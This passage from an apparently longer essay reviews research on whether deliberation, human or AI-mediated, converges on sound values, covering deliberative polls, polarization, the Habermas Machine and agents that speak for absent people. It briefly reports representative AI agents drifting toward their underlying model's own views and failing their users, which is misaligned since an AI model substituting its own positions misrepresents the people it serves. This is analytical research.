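- *Logic puzzles with many constraints.* Longer reasoning sometimes led models to test possibilities without focus and doubt deductions they had already made.

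The researchers counted a decline as inverse scaling only if accuracy fell by more than 2 percent and the confidence intervals did not overlap. They also tried tasks from an earlier contest on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, and found little decline with longer reasoning. Increasing a model's size and lengthening its reasoning can therefore cause different failures.

Training can change how a model responds to extra reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that an untrained model's accuracy at interpreting audio fell sharply as its reasoning got longer, while a model rewarded only for correct answers showed no clear benefit from longer reasoning. When training also rewarded good reasoning and penalized overthinking, accuracy peaked at 77.1 percent with about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, or roughly two sentences.

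So for some tasks there is a best length of deliberation, and it can be short. The researchers found it by comparing the answers reached after different lengths of deliberation with the correct ones. People who run a deliberation about values can't make this comparison, so they might not notice that they had gone past the best stopping point. The student-grades task illustrates this risk, because a model that moves from an obvious consideration to a subtle one may look as if it is becoming more thoughtful. He and colleagues found that models tend to become more confident in whatever they first believed, which is another reason not to treat a long chain of reasoning as evidence of a good answer.

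### When nobody has an answer key

Navajas and colleagues limited their conclusion to general-knowledge questions, where it is easy to judge whether a group is right and nobody votes strategically. People who ride the bus have a stake in whether the town keeps the route, unlike people estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower. We can expect discussion to improve the town's decision in the same way only if we assume that people would argue honestly despite what they stand to gain, that there is a correct answer for their errors to scatter around, and that better moral arguments tend to be more persuasive. A correct calculation of the tower's height has an advantage because others can repeat it. It isn't obvious that a correct moral view, if there is one, has a comparable advantage over a flattering or familiar one.

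Research judgment is somewhere between these cases. A proposed experiment may turn out to be useful or useless, but people have to choose before they know, and they disagree about what makes research valuable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment using AI safety proposals. A language model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

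Before the discussions, the experts' preferences matched those of colleagues from the other pair 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion, for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. However, this compares all the initial judgments with only the most confident later ones. Among confident judgments, agreement rose from 59 to 68 percent, based on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 afterward, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all levels of confidence, agreement fell from 53 to 49 percent.

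Baig and colleagues also tried averaging each pair's initial scores. This gave 57 percent agreement, no better than the confident individual scores, so they think the discussions added something beyond averaging. That may be true for the confident judgments, but the overall figures give little reason to think that a short discussion makes experts converge on a question like this one. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

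The reasons for disagreement are more informative than the rate. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model classify 129 disagreements:

| Main reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, practicality and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
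| The text was confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Discussion can correct a misreading or supply a missing reference, and further experiments could settle some disagreements about what to expect. Disagreements about how to weigh the criteria are more like the disagreement between renters and homeowners, where there may be no error to correct.

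To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher preferred one proposal by at least two points. Other researchers' scores implied the same preference 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred answer 60 percent of the time, and the others scored between 41 percent and the high fifties. Guessing on 92 pairs would, 95 percent of the time, give a score between about 40 and 60 percent, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly.

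With more reasoning, Fable 5's score rose from 48 percent at its lowest effort setting to 60 percent at its highest, and it improved by the same amount when it rated proposals one at a time. None of the four other models in this comparison improved in both formats. Models also showed simple biases. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to.

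Other disagreements between the models and the researchers are harder to call mistakes. Each model rated the proposals separately for importance, practicality and novelty. Fable 5's preferences correlated at 0.75 with its own importance ratings and at 0.12 with its novelty ratings. The researchers' preferences correlated with those same ratings at 0.23 and 0.36. So the model mostly chose what it considered important, while the researchers leaned more toward what the model considered new. The model's importance ratings could be wrong, or the researchers could have favored novelty at the expense of importance. The test uses the researchers' agreement as a proxy for good judgment, so it counts them as right in either case, and a model that weighed the criteria better than they do would lose points for disagreeing with them.

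A low score for agreeing with experts doesn't rule out good judgment about research proposals. The only way to test that judgment is to carry out the research and see which proposals succeed. A town that closes its bus route can likewise count the patients its new clinic treats and the riders who lose their jobs, but it must still decide how to weigh them against each other.

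## Experiments with people deliberating on value questions

Researchers who study people deliberating about immigration, taxes or moral dilemmas have no known correct answers to compare the results with, so each study applies one of the indirect checks on convergence. A deliberation can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States met in Dallas for America in One Room, a deliberative poll on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, recruited them by stratified random sampling, which draws people at random from within different parts of the population. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report that participants rated 47 policy proposals from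 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor) before and after they read a briefing, discussed the issues and questioned experts. Experts with opposing views had checked the briefing for balance. Participants were randomly assigned to groups of about 13 and stayed in them throughout. Moderators tried not to hint at their own views, and participants gave their final ratings in a confidential questionnaire.

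Nobody voted during the weekend or tried to reach a joint decision, and all but three participants finished. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions over roughly the same period, without the briefing or the discussions. Their opinions hardly changed, so the news of those weeks probably doesn't explain the participants' shifts, some of which were very large:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
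|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond to use at age 18 | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Reduce the number of refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

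The parties had been sharply divided on 26 of the 47 proposals. They moved closer together on 22 of those, and Fishkin and colleagues count 20 of these shifts as significant compared with the control group. People who had started at 0 or 10, the ends of the scale, moved toward the other side on all 26. Careless answers alone would produce some of this movement, because someone at the end of a scale can move in only one direction. But this also applies to the control group, and the participants moved significantly more than the control group did.

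The gap between the parties can narrow without either getting closer to the ideal answer. On the bond for newborns, the Democrats' average rating fell from 6.82 to 3.51 and the Republicans' from 2.68 to 1.35, which almost halved the gap. Both parties moved away from the ideal if people would rate the bond at 8 after ideal reflection, but toward it if they would rate the bond at 1.

### What remained a year later

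The organizers asked the policy questions again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. This comes close to asking participants whether they still endorse the result. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues combined the 26 divisive proposals into one liberal-to-conservative score (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). Over the weekend, participants had moved left on four of the five subjects and right on the economy. By July they had moved much of the way back, and once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group, the effect on policy views seemed to have disappeared.

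Participants may have gone along with their group in Dallas and recovered their own opinions at home. Or they may have forgotten what they had learned and returned to their usual friends and news sources, which is the explanation Fishkin and colleagues favor. They argue that the later change does no harm to a public consultation, which is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That seems right for advising a government on a bill. But extrapolated values are supposed to be what people would think with more knowledge, and the July answers don't show whether participants rejected the arguments or just forgot them. The organizers could have found out by giving half the participants the briefing again before the July survey. If forgetting was the cause, that half should have moved back toward the views they held in Dallas.

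The weekend may have had a more lasting effect on voting. Shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. In a two-way race, that difference would be equivalent to about 12 percent of people switching candidates. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth hearing. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, though this knowledge had not increased by the end of the weekend.

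I would be cautious about attributing the whole 24-point gap to deliberation. The leftward movement over the weekend accounts for an increase of only about two percentage points in the probability of voting for Biden. Fishkin and colleagues also modeled the control group's votes and used the model to predict the participants' votes from their answers before the weekend. The predictions were about right for most participants and underestimated support for Biden mainly among those with moderate to slightly liberal views. Part of the gap may therefore have existed before anyone arrived in Dallas.

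Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs (2024) combined 100 empirical studies of democratic innovations, many of them mini-publics, and also found fairly consistent shifts toward more pro-democratic attitudes among participants. This is a good reason to hold mini-publics, but it is not evidence that they reach better answers, because people might become just as enthusiastic about democracy after a friendly weekend with a biased briefing.

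### Like-minded groups that become more extreme

*Group polarization* is the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further that way after talking to each other. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied it with 63 Colorado citizens in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*. People from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

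This result is more informative than the narrowing gap in Dallas. If a question has one ideal answer for everyone, and two groups on opposite sides each move further toward their own side, at least one of them must have moved away from that answer, even if we don't know what it is. If the answer is to the left of both groups, Colorado Springs moved away from it. If it is to the right of both, Boulder did, and if it is between them, both did.

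The argument fails if the two cities have different extrapolated values, because each could then have been moving toward its own. That is possible for affirmative action but harder to believe for global warming, where much of the disagreement is about what is happening to the climate.

There are two common explanations for group polarization. One is social comparison, in which people adjust their opinions to fit in with the others or to stand out in the approved direction. The other is that a like-minded group hears an unbalanced set of arguments, which can mislead even people who reason well. Suppose there are six good arguments for a policy and six equally good ones against it. Each member of a group of supporters knows three arguments for it and one against, a margin of two. Together they know all six arguments for it, but they all know the same argument against. After an honest discussion,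 everyone knows six arguments for the policy and one against, a margin of five. Someone who had heard all twelve would see a tie, so each member has learned something true but moved further from the view they would hold with full information.

### Why moderated polls show less of this

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for similar effects in 21 deliberative polls with roughly 6,000 participants. Fishkin, who devised the method, is a coauthor. They define a person's *full-consideration attitude* as the one that person would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which is very close to an extrapolated value. They acknowledge that nobody ever knows what it is. So they tested for three kinds of change that social pressure should produce, counting each small group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, for 2,601 cases in all:

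- *Homogenization*, in which members' opinions become more alike, occurred in 59.5 percent of cases. It was usually slight.
- *Polarization*, in which the group's average moves toward the nearer end of the scale, occurred in 45.4 percent.
- *Domination*, in which the average moves toward the initial views of the more advantaged members, occurred in 46.4 percent of cases for men, 44.7 percent for the better educated and 48.5 percent for those with higher incomes.

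The average participant moved by about a fifth of the scale, so people were not simply refusing to change their minds. Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants were mostly weighing the merits of the arguments, because social pressure would have produced polarization and domination much more than half the time.

But an error's effects on polarization can also cancel out. Suppose a misleading briefing moves every group a tenth of the scale toward supporting a proposal. Groups that started in favor become more extreme, and groups that started against become more moderate. If there are equal numbers of each, polarization occurs in half the cases and averages zero, even though the briefing has misled everyone. The results are therefore good evidence that deliberative polls avoid the pattern seen in Colorado, but much weaker evidence that participants move toward their full-consideration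 attitudes.

Deliberative polls differ from the Colorado groups in several ways. Random assignment mixes people with different views, the briefing includes arguments the group might not have thought of, and moderators raise points the group has neglected. Luskin and colleagues also emphasize that participants do not have to agree and give their final opinions in private. They say there is little systematic evidence about which of these features matters most.

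Two Finnish experiments suggest that mixing people with opposing views is not essential. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) grouped people with similar views on immigration, but gave them balanced information and trained moderators. Opponents of immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only with other opponents. Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) found that like-minded groups polarized less when they had a facilitator and rules for discussion than when they talked freely. We would expect this from the example with twelve arguments, because a good briefing can supply the missing five as well as an opponent can. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who writes the briefing.

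### Juries that set a price on wrongdoing

When a company has behaved outrageously, American juries can order it to pay punitive damages on top of compensation. How much it deserves to pay is a value question. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) tested whether juries given the same case would agree, using more than 500 mock juries made up of more than 3,000 people.

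After deliberating, juries systematically chose higher awards than their median member had favored beforehand. The researchers attribute this to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a larger award are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one. If so, the shift comes from the kind of argument that persuades juries, not from the particular case. Any deliberation in which one side has more stirring arguments could be skewed in the same way.

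The outcome also depended on whether juries rated how severely to punish or set a sum of money. In the same study, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. So after talking, a jury could decide that a minor offense deserved a milder punishment and still award more money for it.

Deliberation also made the dollar awards less predictable. This is surprising because combining several people's judgments usually reduces random variation. The average of six independent judgments would have a standard deviation about 41 percent as large as a single judgment's. A court that averaged the jurors' private figures would probably treat similar defendants more consistently than one that had the jurors deliberate.

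### Preferences that line up

Deliberation may help people organize a disagreement without resolving it. In the earlier example of three versions of a person choosing between becoming a monk, a parent or a sailor, the majority preferences formed a cycle. Such cycles can't occur if an odd number of voters have *single-peaked* preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that everyone likes options less the further they are from their favorite in either direction.

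In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) use the example of a choice between coal, natural gas and wind power, ordered from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. Someone who likes wind best should prefer gas to coal, and someone who likes coal best should prefer gas to wind. People who like gas best can rank the other two either way. Only rankings that put gas last don't fit the order. If everyone's ranking fits, the median voter's favorite beats every other option in a majority vote.

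The monk, parent and sailor can't be arranged this way, because whichever option goes in the middle, one of the three versions ranks it last. List and colleagues measure how close a group comes by finding the line that fits the most people:

proximity to single-peakedness = number of people who fit the best line / total number of people.

The three versions score 2/3, since any line fits two of them. With three options and no ties, that is the lowest possible score.

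List and colleagues calculated the score before and after deliberation for 13 issues from nine deliberative polls. It rose by 0.101 on average, and by 0.141 on issues that had received little public attention, such as how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity. On the three prominent issues, including whether Australia should become a republic, it did not rise on average. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people had already discussed those issues a great deal.

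Participants did not generally come to agree on what they wanted. A standard index of how many people shared the same first choice rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell on average. So participants often agreed more about how the options were related while agreeing less about which was best.

This kind of structure is useful, but it doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. If everyone ranks coal first, gas second and wind third, the group has a perfect score of 1, and it would have the same score if everyone reversed the ranking. A group that wrongly believed coal was clean could also score 1. The option that would win every pairwise vote changed on eight of the 13 issues, but the scores don't measure whether the new winner was better.

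The line along which participants arrange the options may come from the briefing. A briefing that describes each power source by its cost and pollution makes one arrangement obvious. A briefing that focuses on local jobs might lead people to arrange the same options differently and choose a different winner. Giving separate panels different briefings would show whether this happens.

The score rose by 0.147 among participants who knew the most at the end and by 0.052 among those who knew the least. List and colleagues take this as a sign that people were thinking the issue through, not just copying the rankings of politicians they liked. That is plausible, but how much participants learned was not randomly assigned, and people who learn a lot may also be quicker to see how the options are related.

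### Talking compared with reading

A change of opinion in a deliberative poll could come from the briefing, the discussions or the experts. A 2002 poll in New Haven, Connecticut, separated the effect of the briefing from that of the other two. Half the participants began with the future of the local airport and half with whether nearby towns should share tax revenue, and then they switched. Halfway through, researchers could compare people who had already discussed a subject with people who had received the same briefing but not yet discussed it. According to List and colleagues, most of the increase in single-peakedness came from the discussions at the event.

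Fishkin and colleagues report a similar pattern in opinions. In two polls that separated the parts of the process, people who received only information changed their minds little or not at all. They also cite research in which information that contradicted people's political views sometimes strengthened those views.

If people who have read the arguments change their minds only after discussing them, the discussion must add something. It might make them take seriously a point they had skimmed over, or bring in experiences that weren't in any briefing. In Dallas, many participants talked about relatives or acquaintances who were undocumented immigrants. But discussion might also make people want to please the person sitting next to them. Comparing discussion with reading can't distinguish these effects, though a test like the earlier one with the professor and the student could help.

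A comparison of this kind also doesn't isolate talk among ordinary citizens, because the sessions included questions to experts, who could supply new facts.

### Philosophers who reflect on moral dilemmas

Experiments on individuals avoid social pressure. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether professional philosophers' moral judgments depend on the order in which they consider the cases. They used versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes and causes one death. In one version the person diverts the trolley onto another track, and in another they push someone into its path. People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just considered the push.

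The philosophers were as susceptible as academics in other fields to order effects and to framing, such as whether a choice is described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues did no better, nor did those who said they already had a stable opinion. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case or other ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce the effects either.

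The delay was short, so the experiment shows little about what months of reflection would do. The finding about expertise is more troubling because these philosophers had spent years on such questions. They might still correct themselves if they saw both orders side by side, but someone would first have to notice that order mattered.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had philosophers judge a series of cases and then asked them about general moral principles. The order of the cases affected which principles they endorsed. An order effect is not always a mistake, since a person who has thought about the push may have learned something relevant to diverting the trolley. But that explanation is weaker here, because all the philosophers had considered the same cases before they were asked about principles. The result shows path dependence in real people and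 resembles Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, in which simulated people converged more when they met the cases in the same order. It is also a problem for reflective equilibrium, because a philosopher's principles and judgments could fit together perfectly and still depend on which case came first.

### People who analyze their reasons

Deliberation usually requires people to explain their opinions, and this can interfere with opinions that are hard to put into words. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students taste and rate several brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated the jams did. In a second experiment, they found a similar effect on choices between college courses.

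The experts' preferences were a questionable standard for judging the students' taste in jam, since a student who prefers a brand the experts dislike isn't obviously wrong. A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues (1993) instead measured students' satisfaction with their own choices. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had analyzed their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster than the other students. They were also less happy with their choice when the researchers contacted them three weeks later.

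Wilson and his colleagues think people asked for reasons give the ones that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their preferences to match. A student may be able to explain why a poster is funny but not why a painting is beautiful. If this is right, it supports Wei Dai's worry about amplification, which passes along only what each person writes down. A resident may give the cost of a bus route too much weight because they can state it precisely but can't explain what the route means to a neighborhood.

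These were small decisions about matters of taste, whereas people who weigh policies need facts that first impressions don't contain. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) tested a bolder claim, that people make better complex choices after a distraction than after conscious thought, and found no reliable support for it in a large replication and a meta-analysis. Their result doesn't refute Wilson and Schooler, who varied whether students had to analyze their reasons, not whether they were distracted. But it is a reason not to generalize from the jam study to a rule that less thinking is better.

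### Who brings a divided group together

After asking a live audience to estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, Navajas and colleagues tried a similar procedure on moral questions. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), they asked audiences in two countries to rate how acceptable various controversial actions were. People answered alone, then discussed their answers in groups of three and tried to agree on a number.

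Groups of three with opposing views often reached agreement if the two members at the extremes were unsure and the third confidently held a moderate view. These "confident grays" had the most influence on the group's answer, and the researchers think they acted as mediators. Two panels drawn from the same population could therefore differ in whether they agreed, and on what, just because one included a confident gray and the other didn't.

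Confidence in a moderate view may come from careful thought about both sides, in which case other people have good reason to listen. It can also come from never having appreciated how strong the arguments on either side are. People who wanted to abolish slavery immediately were once a small minority, and their position was considered extreme. If a confident moderate had persuaded them to support gradual reform, the result would have counted as a successful consensus in an experiment like this one.

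## Experiments with AI mediators and simulated deliberators

Navajas and colleagues found that groups found common ground more easily when one member was a confident moderate. Organizers can't rely on every group having such a member, but they can give every group the same AI mediator. Some researchers have also replaced the participants, either with agents that represent particular people or with simulated citizens who don't represent any specific person.

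### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, and published their experiments with it in 2024. Groups of up to five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to each other. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

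1. Each person writes a short paragraph giving their opinion and reasons.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show.
4. The members rank those drafts themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
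5. The system uses the critiques to write and select revised statements. The members rank these, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The team found that the simulated election in step 3 did the most to produce statements people endorsed, so the system's success depends heavily on predicting what each person will accept.

The voting rule also affects which statement wins. Suppose three members score statement A at 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and statement B at 6, 6 and 5. A has the higher total, but B is better for the least satisfied member. An earlier 2022 version of the system could use either standard. The Habermas Machine instead uses the Schulze method, which is based only on how people rank the statements. It would choose A because two of the three members prefer it. Rankings remove the need to compare how strongly different people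 feel, and give people less reason to exaggerate.

### More agreement and less division

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that more than 5,700 people took part in the evaluations and that more than 56 percent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. The lead is modest, but the AI wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. The team considers speed, fairness and the potential to serve larger groups more important than beating human mediators.

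Groups were also less divided after the process than before it. The researchers repeated the experiment with a demographically representative sample of the UK, and on some topics separate groups moved in the same direction, which is some evidence of reliability. But every group had the same mediator, which could mislead them all in the same way. The researchers tested whether bias in the statements predicted how people's beliefs changed, and found no relationship.

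A narrower gap is hard to interpret. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, consider someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of views about immigration after a short conversation with an AI. The person may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to something that sounds authoritative. Social pressure seems less likely with the Habermas Machine than in a face-to-face group, since the participants never met and almost none reported unwanted pressure. Deference is harder to rule out, because participants saw the AI's statements as more impartial than those of human mediators.

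The first statements weighted minority and majority views in proportion to their numbers, so one dissenter in a group of five would have about a fifth of the influence. The statements revised after the critiques gave minorities more than their share, possibly because people who are happy with a draft have little to say about it. The extra weight helps if the aim is a statement everyone can accept, but it distorts the result if the aim is to report what the group thinks.

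### Accepting a statement and believing it

The most basic objection to using the Habermas Machine as a stand-in for ideal reflection is that it looks for common ground rather than the views people would reach through such reflection. Tessler and colleagues define common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. Five people who disagree about the voting age might all accept that young people deserve a say in decisions that affect them. They would all endorse that statement without having learned anything about whether 16-year-olds should vote.

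Zaghouani summarizes a related criticism by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. Optimizing for approval may also reward the wrong things. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, support using AI to help people deliberate but warn that users may prefer being validated to being challenged, and agreement to productive disagreement.

Tessler and colleagues reply that the statements are proposals, which people can criticize, revise or reject before anyone makes a decision. A statement can also list the points on which a group still disagrees, which gives the group an agenda for its next discussion. This is a good defense of the system as a drafting aid, but it gives no reason to treat the statement as an estimate of what people would think after years of reflection, and the team doesn't claim it is one.

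The model that predicts people's rankings learned from rankings they gave on the spot. Developers could bring its predictions closer to people's reflective judgments by training it on rankings people gave a month later, after hearing the best objections to each statement. It would then rank statements higher if they survive more scrutiny. This would still fall far short of ideal reflection, but vague statements might lose some of their advantage.

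The team's January 2026 paper describes several other limitations. The experiments assumed that people reported their opinions honestly, but participants with real political stakes might not. The original design did not assess whether the opinions it combined were well informed. The predictions might also be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English, in which case even a fair voting rule would produce unfair results.

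A statement that thousands of people endorse may be too bland to be useful, and it would be hard to check against all their opinions. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The AI mediator would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, then among the ten resulting clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage. But if six out of ten were enough to prevail each time, a view held by only 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 residents could win if they sat at the right tables. Random seating would make this unlikely.

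Zaghouani proposes that every statement include a line naming the value conflicts it leaves unresolved. The system would check whether someone's contribution affected a passage by rewriting the passage without it. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues would give up agreement as a goal. In their prototype, CONSIDER, a person argues with an AI that defends an opposing moral view, in order to understand their own position better. This avoids rewarding bland compromises, but the developers could no longer judge the tool by whether people change their minds and would need another way to measure success.

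### Agents that speak for absent people

Even with a mediator, people still have to read and write. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this for them. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes about their views. It can then join discussions by itself, write the opinion it expects the user to hold, and rank possible group statements. When the researchers analyzed the site, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

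The agents that worked from their notes alone wrote suspiciously similar opinions. Two such opinions in the same deliberation had an average similarity of 0.745, on a scale where 1 means essentially the same meaning, compared with 0.649 when the agents had first interviewed their users on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 agents working from notes alone began their opinions with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes about their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

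Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own views were filling in for what the agents didn't know. That is plausible, but only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, and people who choose to do an interview may already have more unusual views. Diversity is also only a proxy for accuracy, since two agents could write very different opinions and both be wrong about their users.

Users can correct their agents, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through a site-hosted agent, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, or may never have checked it. The site also has no way to distinguish corrections of an agent's errors from changes in a user's opinion.

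The researchers compared ten ways of combining the opinions, using language models to judge which statement would represent each user better. They concluded that statements specific enough for a policymaker to act on tend to be less representative, but the judges' verdicts differed too much to support this firmly. When the researchers asked for a specific statement, one judge picked it over a standard statement in 26 percent of its clear verdicts, and the other in 87 percent.

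### How closely the agents match their people

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked people what they thought of being represented this way. Each of the 746 American participants tried three procedures on different AI policy topics. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote a policy without discussion. Each policy divided a budget among four priorities.

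Participants gave average satisfaction ratings of 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent, and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. That figure is consistent with the results of one of their questionnaires, but in these direct ratings the agents closed only a little over half of the gap.

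Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. This is encouraging evidence that the agents matched participants' pre-discussion opinions, but it depends on participants noticing when a fluent agent has changed the emphasis of their views.

There is less evidence about how well the agents matched participants afterward. When an agent spoke for them, participants' own budgets still changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points between the start and end of the procedure, compared with 15.4 points when they spoke for themselves. Some of this change could be ordinary inconsistency, which can't be separated out because there was no comparison group that answered twice without a procedure in between. To the extent that participants did change their minds, an agent that faithfully defended their original budget would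 no longer have represented their views by the end.

An agent that changes its position during a discussion may not do any better. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, in which agents with assigned political positions drifted toward the underlying model's views as they debated. If an agent changes its position, its user can't tell whether it found an argument that would have persuaded the user or just drifted.

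Researchers could test this by having a person join one discussion while their agent joins a similar one on the same topic, and comparing the two final budgets. They would also need to know how much the person's own answers vary between similar discussions. The experiment with 746 people can't provide this comparison because each person used each procedure on a different topic.

An accurate agent may still have too much or too little influence. In 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues measured how close the group's budget came to each person's preferred one:

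similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets.

If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group divides it equally, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, so the similarity is 80.

People had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, to be less cooperative, or to ask for specific numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later, or if they were based on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. Telling an agent to rely on structured logic instead of personal stories and emotional appeals made no detectable difference. These results are far from Habermas's ideal, in which only the better argument counts. They also suggest that someone who understood the system could gain influence without having better reasons.

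In an earlier set of 1,000 discussions, the agents wrote policy statements in ordinary language instead of dividing a budget. They agreed at the first opportunity, and the simulated people they represented were easily satisfied. The researchers switched to budgets because giving more money to one priority leaves less for another, which makes it harder to hide disagreements behind general wording.

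### A simulated assembly as a training target

Developers can also use simulated people to decide what values to train into a model. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) changed the preferences of a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match those of what they called a simulated citizens' assembly. They wrote 12,746 questions about which of two outcomes was preferable. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 percent fall in global poverty.

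For each question, a larger model simulated six American citizens. Their age, occupation, income and other details came from census data, and the researchers assigned each a political party at random. Each simulated citizen voted for one outcome, and the researchers trained the small model to choose each outcome with a probability equal to its share of the votes. If four of the six voted for outcome A, for instance, the target probability for A was two-thirds.

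The small model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent on questions it had not been trained on. This shows that developers can shift a model's stated preferences toward a collective target and that the shift carries over to new questions of the same kind.

The target is weaker than its name suggests, because the six simulated citizens did not hear evidence, talk to each other or reconsider. This was closer to an opinion poll than to a citizens' assembly. Success was measured against the simulated votes rather than the votes of real people, whereas Leike's proposal included a comparison with real mini-publics.

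Six votes are also too few to measure opinion reliably on a close question. If 60 percent of all such simulated citizens prefer an outcome, a random six will give it a majority only 54 percent of the time, tie 28 percent of the time, and favor the other outcome 18 percent of the time. No model could reliably predict the majority in votes this close, so agreement of 90.6 percent suggests that most of the votes were lopsided. The result therefore shows little about contested value questions, where people would most want an assembly's help.

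The instructions to the simulated citizens also affected the assembly's politics. The researchers told Democrats not to assume far-left views and Republicans not to assume moderate ones, perhaps to correct for how the model usually plays each party. But the simulated citizens' views then depended partly on the researchers' judgment about what typical Democrats and Republicans believe.

### Moral verdicts that depend on who speaks first

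Language models can debate a moral question without representing any particular person's views. Unlike in the chat-room experiment, researchers can't score the resulting verdicts for accuracy, but they can test whether the verdicts depend on the debate's format.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose the posts that had divided commenters most. The models could blame the writer, the other people involved, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. They debated for up to four rounds and were told to put the correct verdict ahead of agreement.

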